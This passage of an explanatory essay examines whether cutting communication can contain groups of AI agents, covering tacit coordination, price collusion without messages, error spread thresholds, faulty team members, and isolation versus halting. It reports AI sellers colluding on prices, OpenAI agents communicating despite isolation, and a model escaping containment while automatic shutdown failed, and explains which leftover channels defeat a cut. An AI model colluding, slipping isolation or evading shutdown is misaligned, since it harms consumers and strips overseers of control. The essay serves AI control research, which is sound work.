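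The designer has to tell Other-Play which labels are interchangeable. Even then, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, separately trained agents may settle on incompatible strategies if several tie for the best score. A tie-breaking rule solves this, but an arbitrary rule that everyone knows beforehand is the kind of convention that separately trained agents are supposed to lack.

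### Choosing what stands out

Real options usually have names, and people use these names to settle on the same option. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out to everyone a focal point. If two people each chose a number from 1 to 100 at random, they would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. If everyone chose one of these three at random, two people would match a third of the time.

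In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Under one instruction, participants simply picked an option. Under another, they earned points only if they chose the same option as an unseen partner. The table shows how often two participants matched, as a multiple of the rate expected from random choice. Each model column pools large models from one family.

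| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models matched their partners' choices about as well as people did, or better. People improved greatly when they had a reason to match, while the models improved only a little. Most of the models' success therefore seems to come from shared habits rather than from thinking about a partner. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in the list, which fails if the partner sees the list in a different order.

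One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match a partner mostly chose Florida and succeeded 58% of the time. The models tended to choose the first option listed. When the prompt advised them to choose the option least like the others, they favoured Ontario, the only one outside the United States. With that advice, they matched 99% of the time when told simply to pick, but only 57% of the time when told to match a partner. A person paired with one of these models would often have failed to match it, because the person would have chosen Florida and the model Ontario.

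For another question, about times of the week, a prompt told the models to answer like people from Nottingham. Nearly all of them chose Saturday night, and they matched 95% of the time. In both cases, the prompt worked much like a convention agreed beforehand. Without such a prompt, a mixed group of models from different families did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions.

### Copies of the same model

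Copies of one model can match on a choice that would not stand out to anyone else. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a game, 18 of them independently named their branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two agents drawn at random from the 30 both used that name is 35% (18/30 × 17/29). In another experiment, several agents given no guidance on subject matter called their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

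If every copy chooses option i with probability pᵢ, two copies match with probability Σpᵢ² and differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ². A stronger shared preference for some options therefore makes the copies more likely to match and less likely to differ by the same amount.

The benefit appears in the stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag brings the highest reward if the others join in, while a safer choice brings a smaller one. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents from four model families never cooperated without messages. Agents from one family cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them.

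*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* told each agent that the others were running the same model. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible joint result in five of seven types of game. But in games that reward players for choosing differently, several small open models came closer to the worst possible result than to what independent random choices would give. If two copies have nothing to tell them apart, each takes the first of two options with the same probability p, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless scored at least 0.86 in these games, on a scale where 1 is the best result, perhaps because the agents had different roles as Player 1 and Player 2. Coordination was much worse in the benchmark's team games, but these included only open models with up to 14 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

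Suppose Anthropic's 30 agents had been choosing among 30 jobs instead of naming branches. With 18 agents on the same job, the group would have covered at most 13 jobs. Independent random choices would cover about 19 on average. If the agents were numbered from 1 to 30, they could cover all 30 jobs by each taking the job that matched their number.

Anthropic's agents failed in a similar way when they flooded the job queue described earlier. Constant requests might help a single agent get a place, but they are useless when every agent sends them. A rule to wait a random time after each refusal would have reduced the flood without any messages between agents. However, the agents' similarity may not be the whole cause, because an agent could gain by ignoring the rule while the others obeyed it. A varied group of selfish agents might have flooded the queue too.

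### Traces in a shared environment

Ants coordinate through marks they leave on the ground, a process biologists call stigmergy. An ant returning from food lays down a scent that other ants tend to follow. If one route takes one minute each way and another takes two, an ant on the short route makes twice as many trips in an hour and marks it twice as often. The stronger scent attracts more ants, which strengthen it further, while the scent on the longer route evaporates. The colony ends up on the short route even though no ant has compared the two.

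Software agents can use files in the same way. An agent that finds a half-finished function can complete it, and one that finds a note showing that a job is taken can choose a different job. Cutting all communication would mean removing shared files, but agents that still act in the same world can see some effects of each other's actions, which are harder to remove.

Traces can also be out of date. A scent trail may lead to food that is already gone, and a strong trail can keep ants on a long route after a shorter one opens. Similarly, a note claiming a job may remain after the agent that wrote it has crashed.

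### Sellers that watch each other's prices

Sellers in a market can see each other's public prices without exchanging messages. Anthropic ran pricing games with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion but does not report how high the prices were. Sellers with equal costs may also match prices when they compete hard, so the matching alone is weak evidence of collusion.

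Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, measured how high prices can go without communication. They used much simpler programs. Two simulated sellers repeatedly choose from 15 prices at the same time, and the cheaper one attracts more buyers. Each seller remembers both prices from the previous round, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and price, it stores an estimate of long-run profit. After every round it updates the estimate it has just used:

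new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + δ · best estimate in the new situation)

In this method, called Q-learning, α sets the speed of learning and δ sets how much future profit counts. Sellers choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

In the main experiment, the two sellers earned 85% of the extra profit they could have gained by acting as a monopoly instead of competing. Three sellers earned 64%, and four earned 56%. Sellers that could not remember past prices gained little, which suggests that seeing each other's prices took the place of messages.

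The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price too, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven rounds. The seller that cut first lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Economists usually require evidence of such punishment before they call high prices collusion.

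#### Criticisms and replies

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that similar programs also reached high prices when they had no memory or cared only about immediate profit. Punishment cannot explain those prices, so the programs had failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that the cause was how those programs experimented. The programs started with estimates of what each price would earn that were far too high, so they tried each price until its estimate came down, then stopped experimenting. Calvano and colleagues tested random experimentation in the same kind of market, where goods cost 1 to supply and buyers pay up to 2. Programs without memory then settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

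Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether sellers' response to a competitor's price cut is punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers and reproduced both the high prices and the response to a price cut. But most sellers responded the same way when their competitor raised its price. In 914 pairs, the sellers returned to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 starting situations, so their recovery after a price cut does not show that they were responding to cheating.

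A single price cut was seldom profitable, but a seller could have earned 17.5% more on average by following the best possible series of price changes against its partner. The programs never found this series because they had stopped experimenting.

Calvano and colleagues had already offered a partial defence. In 2020, they pointed out that after a small price cut, both sellers cut prices further before raising them again, which looks more like punishment than a simple return to normal. In 2023, they noted that some standard punishment strategies also respond to price rises, though they were puzzled that the programs had learned to do this. Neither point explains why a better plan was available. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the possible gain fell but was still 10.4%.

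The high prices depend on which sellers are paired. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, sellers that had trained together averaged 0.669. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs and switched learning off, the average fell to 0.134. Like the Hanabi agents, the sellers had learned to work with one partner. If learning stays on, new pairs partly recover the high prices over tens of thousands of rounds.

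Q-learning is also a doubtful model of real markets. At moderate settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms use the method widely. High prices can also arise without coordination. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple pricing programs with a wrong model of demand can set high prices without threats.

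#### Language models as sellers

Language models already know about markets, so they don't have to learn to price by trial and error. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents running DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly without communicating. The researchers told patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

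| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

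The agents exchanged no messages, but giving one of them less information about its competitor's past prices removed about two thirds of the price increase. Differences between the sellers also tended to weaken coordination, but a difference in model size did not. A large and a small model still charged 21% above the competitive level, with the large one leading and the small one following.

Removing a message channel may do little to lower prices if sellers can still watch each other. Competition law may not prevent high prices either. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), they are generally lawful if the sellers never communicate, because the legal definition of collusion requires an agreement.

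### Private facts and unexpected changes

An agent cannot learn what only its partner knows from plans, focal points or shared habits, so these help no more than a shared seed does in the task of comparing two random bits. A trace can reveal a private fact, but only if one agent acts on that fact and the other can see the action. Even then, the other agent may misread it. For example, a seller that learns of a coming shortage may raise its price. Its competitors will see the increase but not the reason, and could take it for a mistake or an invitation to charge more.

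An unexpected change causes similar trouble. Suppose two agents travelling by different roads have agreed to meet at a bridge, and one finds its road closed. Both might consider the railway station the obvious alternative, but the other agent may not know about the closure. It would then wait at the bridge while the first agent waits at the station. A backup plan would help only if the agents had foreseen the closure and could both find out about it.

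## Whether cutting communication can contain a group of agents

An operator who cuts communication to contain a group may want to weaken the group, stop errors or bad goals from spreading, or gain time to investigate. A cut can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. For example, a cut that leaves a group with 80% of its ability hardly weakens it, but may still keep an error from reaching most of the agents.

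### Lowering ability and gaining time

Suppose a project has ten stages and is worth nothing until all ten are complete. A single agent can do nine of them, but the remaining stage requires two agents to combine facts that neither can find out without the other. After a full cut, the agents still complete nine stages, but the project fails. Their retained share is therefore 90% if the score counts stages and zero if it counts finished projects.

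The cut contains the group if only the finished project does harm, but not if one of the nine surviving stages is harmful by itself, such as stealing a password. The joint stage must also be impossible for one agent to complete. If a lone agent had a 5% chance of getting through with each guess, and could tell when a guess had worked, it would succeed within 50 guesses 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Average retained shares, like those for ALEM and AgentWorld, don't show which projects would fail outright.

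Cutting communication can also slow a group down without making any task impossible. One agent working at the same pace would have needed years for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that 1,000 agents finished in little more than a day. An operator could gain a lot of time on work like this, even if each agent could do all of it alone, but would gain almost nothing on work that divides into independent pieces. In the simulated rescue, for example, agents that couldn't communicate were as fast as those that could.

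### When errors spread and when they die out

Suppose that one agent in a group comes to believe, wrongly, that a certain safety check is broken and everyone can ignore it. It tells its neighbours, some of them believe it, and they tell theirs. The mathematics of infectious disease applies here too. Let each agent exchange messages with k others. A carrier of the error passes it to any one neighbour at rate β, and carriers notice and drop the error at rate δ. While few agents hold the error, each carrier passes it on to about

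R = kβ ÷ δ

others before dropping it. If R is above 1, the error can take hold and persist. If R is below 1, the error dies out after an average of at most 1 ÷ (1 − R) cases, including the first.

For example, suppose each agent has 20 neighbours, and a carrier persuades each of them at a rate of 10% per hour and takes an hour on average to notice the error. Then R is 2, and in the simplest version of the model, about half the group believes the error at any time if it takes hold. If the operator closes links until each agent has 8 neighbours, R falls to 0.8, and the error dies out after about five cases. Faster checking would work just as well, since R would also be 0.8 if the agents kept all 20 neighbours but noticed errors after 24 minutes on average.

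In real networks, some agents have far more links than others. Let pᵢ be the chance that agent i holds the error. Then

rate of change of pᵢ ≤ β · (sum of pⱼ over i's neighbours) − δ · pᵢ

The right-hand side can overstate the spread, because agents that already hold the error cannot catch it again. The next step is to write the network as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 where two agents share a link and a 0 where they don't. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of this table, the error dies out whenever

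β ÷ δ < 1 ÷ λ₁

This limit is the epidemic threshold. When every agent has k neighbours, λ₁ equals k, and the condition is the same as R < 1.

Because of this threshold, a few links can matter more than all the others. Suppose 400 agents communicate only through a coordinator. The average agent has about two links, but λ₁ is √399, or about 20, so the threshold is about the same as in a network where every agent has 20 neighbours. Cutting off the coordinator stops the spread completely, while cutting off ten ordinary agents lowers λ₁ only from 20.0 to 19.7.

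If agents never drop an error, there is no threshold below which limited communication stops it from spreading. An error in a shared file that nobody checks will eventually reach every agent with a route to that file, and the operator can stop it only by closing every route or correcting the file.

The operator also has to act early. In the example with 20 neighbours, the number of carriers at first multiplies by about 2.7 every hour, from one to about 3 after an hour and 20 after three hours. Suppose the operator divides a group of 1,000 into ten parts of 100, with the carriers scattered at random. If the operator does this after one hour, each part has a 73% chance of containing no carrier (0.9³), so about seven of the ten parts are clean. After three hours, the chance is 12% (0.9²⁰), so only about one part is clean.

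Language-model agents do not pick up beliefs at a fixed rate. An agent may doubt one message but believe five that agree, which would make a new error easier to stop and an established one harder to remove. The threshold is therefore more useful for comparing possible cuts than for predicting how far a particular error will spread.

### Teams with one faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much damage one faulty agent does to a team when all communication channels stay open. They tested six existing designs for teams of two to five agents, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, on coding, maths, translation and text evaluation. Without telling the other agents, they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by putting errors directly into its messages,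 usually in a fifth of the lines or sentences.

| Team structure | How messages flow | Average drop in performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | Some agents work in parallel, and a higher-level agent compares their answers | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages with each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

One of the hierarchical teams has two debaters and a judge. If one debater is faulty, the judge still sees the other's answer. One of the linear teams has an analyst, a coder and a tester, and if the coder is faulty, the team has no other version of the code. The hierarchical teams may therefore have done well because two agents did the same job, not because one agent was in charge.

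The study covers only two designs for each structure, and its figures for hierarchical teams are inconsistent. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two ways of introducing errors, which would put them level with flat teams. The weakness of linear teams is better supported.

Performance fell most in coding, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in maths, 5.4% in text evaluation and 4.7% in translation. Teams with no faulty members scored only about 5 points higher than a single agent, so one faulty member could cancel the whole benefit of teamwork. In that case, an operator who closed every channel and relied on one sound agent would lose no performance.

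Faulty agents did more harm when they gave the orders. One coding team scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. This fits the calculation for the coordinator above, although Huang and colleagues measured the damage from one agent's bad messages and did not study errors that turn other agents faulty.

They also tested two safeguards that keep the channels open. They told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector that corrected messages on the way. One team had an analyst, a coder and a tester, so cutting off the coder would have left the tester with nothing to test. This team scored 76.2 without a faulty agent and 43.3 when the coder had faulty instructions. Adding both safeguards raised the score to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss.

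Checking messages may work less well against an agent trying to mislead its teammates. In one of the paper's examples, all six teams could be fooled by a code comment stating that the bug was fixed. The models are also old, and newer ones are probably better at both finding and hiding mistakes.

### The case for cutting links

The strongest reason to control the links between agents is that a group may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) may first appear as a "patchwork" of connected agents that each fall short of it. The agents could work together as employees do in a company, or trade in a market, where prices combine information that no single trader has. Developers also have a reason to build such groups, since narrow specialists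 may be cheaper than one general system for some jobs. Yet most work on AI safety has assumed a single powerful system.

As an invented example of how much communication links could add, suppose that ten agents each have a different skill. Together they can do 10 kinds of task that need one skill, 45 that need two and 120 that need three, for a total of 175. If all communication is cut, they can do only the 10 single-skill kinds, or about 6%. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would also find only those 10. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is safe.

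The argument depends on the skills being spread across different agents. A single agent with all ten skills could still do all 175 kinds of task after a full cut. In a market, the agents belong to many companies, so nobody may have the power to cut communication between them. Agents could also still coordinate through public prices, as the sellers that matched prices without messages did.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists three ways groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Cutting communication would hinder collusion, where agents cooperate against people's interests. But it could cause miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way. It could either reduce or worsen conflict, because agents could no longer exchange threats or negotiate.

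A cut would also affect the paper's seven risk factors in different ways. It should weaken network effects, in which a small change spreads through the group, and destabilising dynamics, in which agents' reactions to each other form a feedback loop. It should also make it harder for a group to develop goals or abilities of its own (emergent agency) and close some routes for agents to attack each other. But information asymmetries would get worse, since each agent would know less of what the others know, and agents would find it harder to make commitments and build trust. Selection pressures, which favour some kinds of agent over others in training and in the market, would stay much the same.

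Whether to cut communication therefore depends on the group. The paper's case studies include AI networks that spread falsehoods and driving agents that fail to coordinate. Fewer links would probably help in the first case, but blocking signals between self-driving cars could make the roads more dangerous.

### Objections to relying on a cut

#### Each agent keeps its own ability

Cutting all communication cannot bring a group below what its members can do alone, and that level is rising quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities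 are improving rapidly*, 2026). Most of METR's tasks involve software.

As a rough guide, if an agent with a 27-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, it would complete a 4-hour task 90% of the time and a 270-hour task about 0.1% of the time. Isolation would do little to prevent a harm that takes a skilled person an afternoon to cause, but it might prevent one that takes nearly seven working weeks.

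Whether cutting communication can contain a group depends on how many agents try the task. If 1,000 isolated agents each attempted the 270-hour task, there would be a 62% chance that at least one succeeded, assuming their failures were independent. Copies of one model probably fail in similar places, so the true figure would be lower. Still, if a single success is enough to do harm, the operator has to consider the chance that any agent in the group succeeds, even if the agents never communicate.

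The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the estimated growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, a cut in communication that contains a group today may not contain the same number of newer agents next year.

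This objection is decisive only if a single agent could cause the harm alone. An operator can check this by testing one agent with all the tools and information it would keep after the cut. The test must also allow as many attempts as the group would have.

#### Agents keep what they have already shared

Cutting every channel between agents can still fail to contain them if the cut comes too late, because they keep the information they have already exchanged. In the ten-stage project, if the two agents exchange their facts before the cut, they can still complete all ten stages, and the cut at most delays them.

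However, shared knowledge goes out of date. If there is a 10% chance each day of a change that makes the agents' plan useless, the plan has a 48% chance of still being useful after a week and a 4% chance after a month. The silent teams in AgentWorld had trouble with written plans for much the same reason.

An operator can also restart language-model agents without their notes and earlier messages. This works only if the operator finds every saved copy of them. It does not remove what the model learned in training, including the habits that lead agents running the same model to make the same choices without communicating. Restarting also destroys useful work, and the operator should first save the agents' records as evidence.

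#### Shared tools and storage are also channels

A group of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, but 99 links are enough to connect everyone, so an operator could close 98% of the links and still leave a route between every two agents. A single file that all of them can read and change would also connect them. The route doesn't have to carry much information, since a few bits were enough in the lookup task.

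In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation communicated anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that by pooling their work, the agents achieved much more than any one of them probably could have alone.

An operator can give each agent its own copy of the tools and storage it needs and test whether the separation holds. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to break out of their isolated environments. Such a test can reveal weaknesses, but a more capable model might find a way out that the tested models missed. Separate storage also prevents agents from building on each other's work, and many software projects use a group of agents for that purpose.

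How much a leftover channel matters depends on why the operator cuts communication. A narrow channel may be tolerable if the goal is to stop an error from spreading, because fewer messages mean a lower R. But a single leftover message could defeat the cut if it contains the one fact an agent needs from another to complete a harmful project.

#### A cut may block the stop order

If an operator sends orders through a coordinator, cutting the coordinator's links also cuts the operator off from the other agents. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related problem. An agent may create subagents, such as copies of itself on other machines, that "may not get the message" when the operator shuts down the original.

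Relaying orders from agent to agent is unreliable even when communication hasn't been cut. If an order has to pass through ten agents in turn, and each passes it on 95% of the time, it gets through only 60% of the time. An agent that has picked up a bad goal may not pass the order on at all.

The operator can avoid much of this problem by closing the links between agents while keeping a direct line to each one. If software agents run on the operator's own computers, the operator can stop the computers from running the model, without relying on the agents to read a stop order. A lease, which is permission to act that expires by itself, covers agents that the operator can't reach. Each agent needs a safe way to stop when its lease expires, so a drone has to land, while a delivery robot can stop where it is. These measures may all fail against a copy of an agent on someone else's computer.

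### Isolating agents or halting them

Isolated agents keep working, while halted agents do nothing until someone restarts them. Halting therefore avoids several of the objections above, because a halted agent cannot use its own ability, what it has already learned or a channel the operator overlooked. However, halting cannot undo harm already done or stop copies outside the operator's control.

Stopping the agents can also be fast. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, 100 agents can do less than one agent-hour of work. If the operator isolated them instead and spent two hours deciding what to do, the agents would do another 200 agent-hours of work.

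OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that this system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and that output stops if the system goes down. The agents therefore need a working connection to keep running, as they would with a lease. A switch that needs a signal to stop the agents would leave them running if the connection broke.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, and noticing the problem can take much longer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026, a monitor at OpenAI raised an alert within 15 minutes of a research model getting around its restrictions. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That is more than 250 times the 35 seconds OpenAI published two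 months later.

Delays like this may get longer. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) quotes an investigator who thinks the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than AI's ability to help people oversee them.

Isolation that the operator sets up in advance has an advantage over halting because it limits the agents before anyone notices a problem, while halting has no effect until someone or something gives the order. OpenAI uses both. It trains research models without live internet access and keeps them in isolated environments, but according to EconoTimes it has learned that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models.

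When an alarm is false, halting the agents wastes more work than isolating them. Suppose 1,000 agents are working, only one alarm in 50 is real, and each alarm takes an hour to investigate. An operator who halts the agents every time loses 50,000 agent-hours of work for each real problem. If the agents can keep up 80% of their output in isolation, isolating them loses only 10,000. But during the real alarm, the isolated agents have another hour in which they could do harm. Whether saving 40,000 agent-hours justifies that risk depends on how much harm one agent could do alone in an hour.

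### When a cut helps

Cutting communication lowers what a group can achieve only if it removes something that a harmful task requires and a lone agent cannot replace, such as a fact known only to another agent or another agent's help at the right moment. The operator has to cut off both direct messages and shared storage before the agents exchange any such fact. The operator cannot know whether the cut is enough without testing what one agent can do alone.

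Cutting communication can more easily stop an error from spreading, because the cut only has to bring the network below the epidemic threshold. The agents can therefore keep many of their useful links, especially if they also check each other's work. The operator should first cut off the agents and files that reach the most others, before the error has spread throughout the network. If the faulty agent is known, removing it alone may be enough, unless other agents have already picked up the error or no other agent can do its job.

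A cut gains time only if the agents had been relying on each other, because otherwise it will not slow the group down. The operator also needs to have a next step ready. If the operator can safely halt the agents, that is usually better. A cut is more useful when the agents cannot safely stop partway through a job, or when they run on other people's computers but communicate through a network that the operator controls. In an emergency, the operator should close the links between agents first and keep the direct line to each agent open until that agent has stopped.
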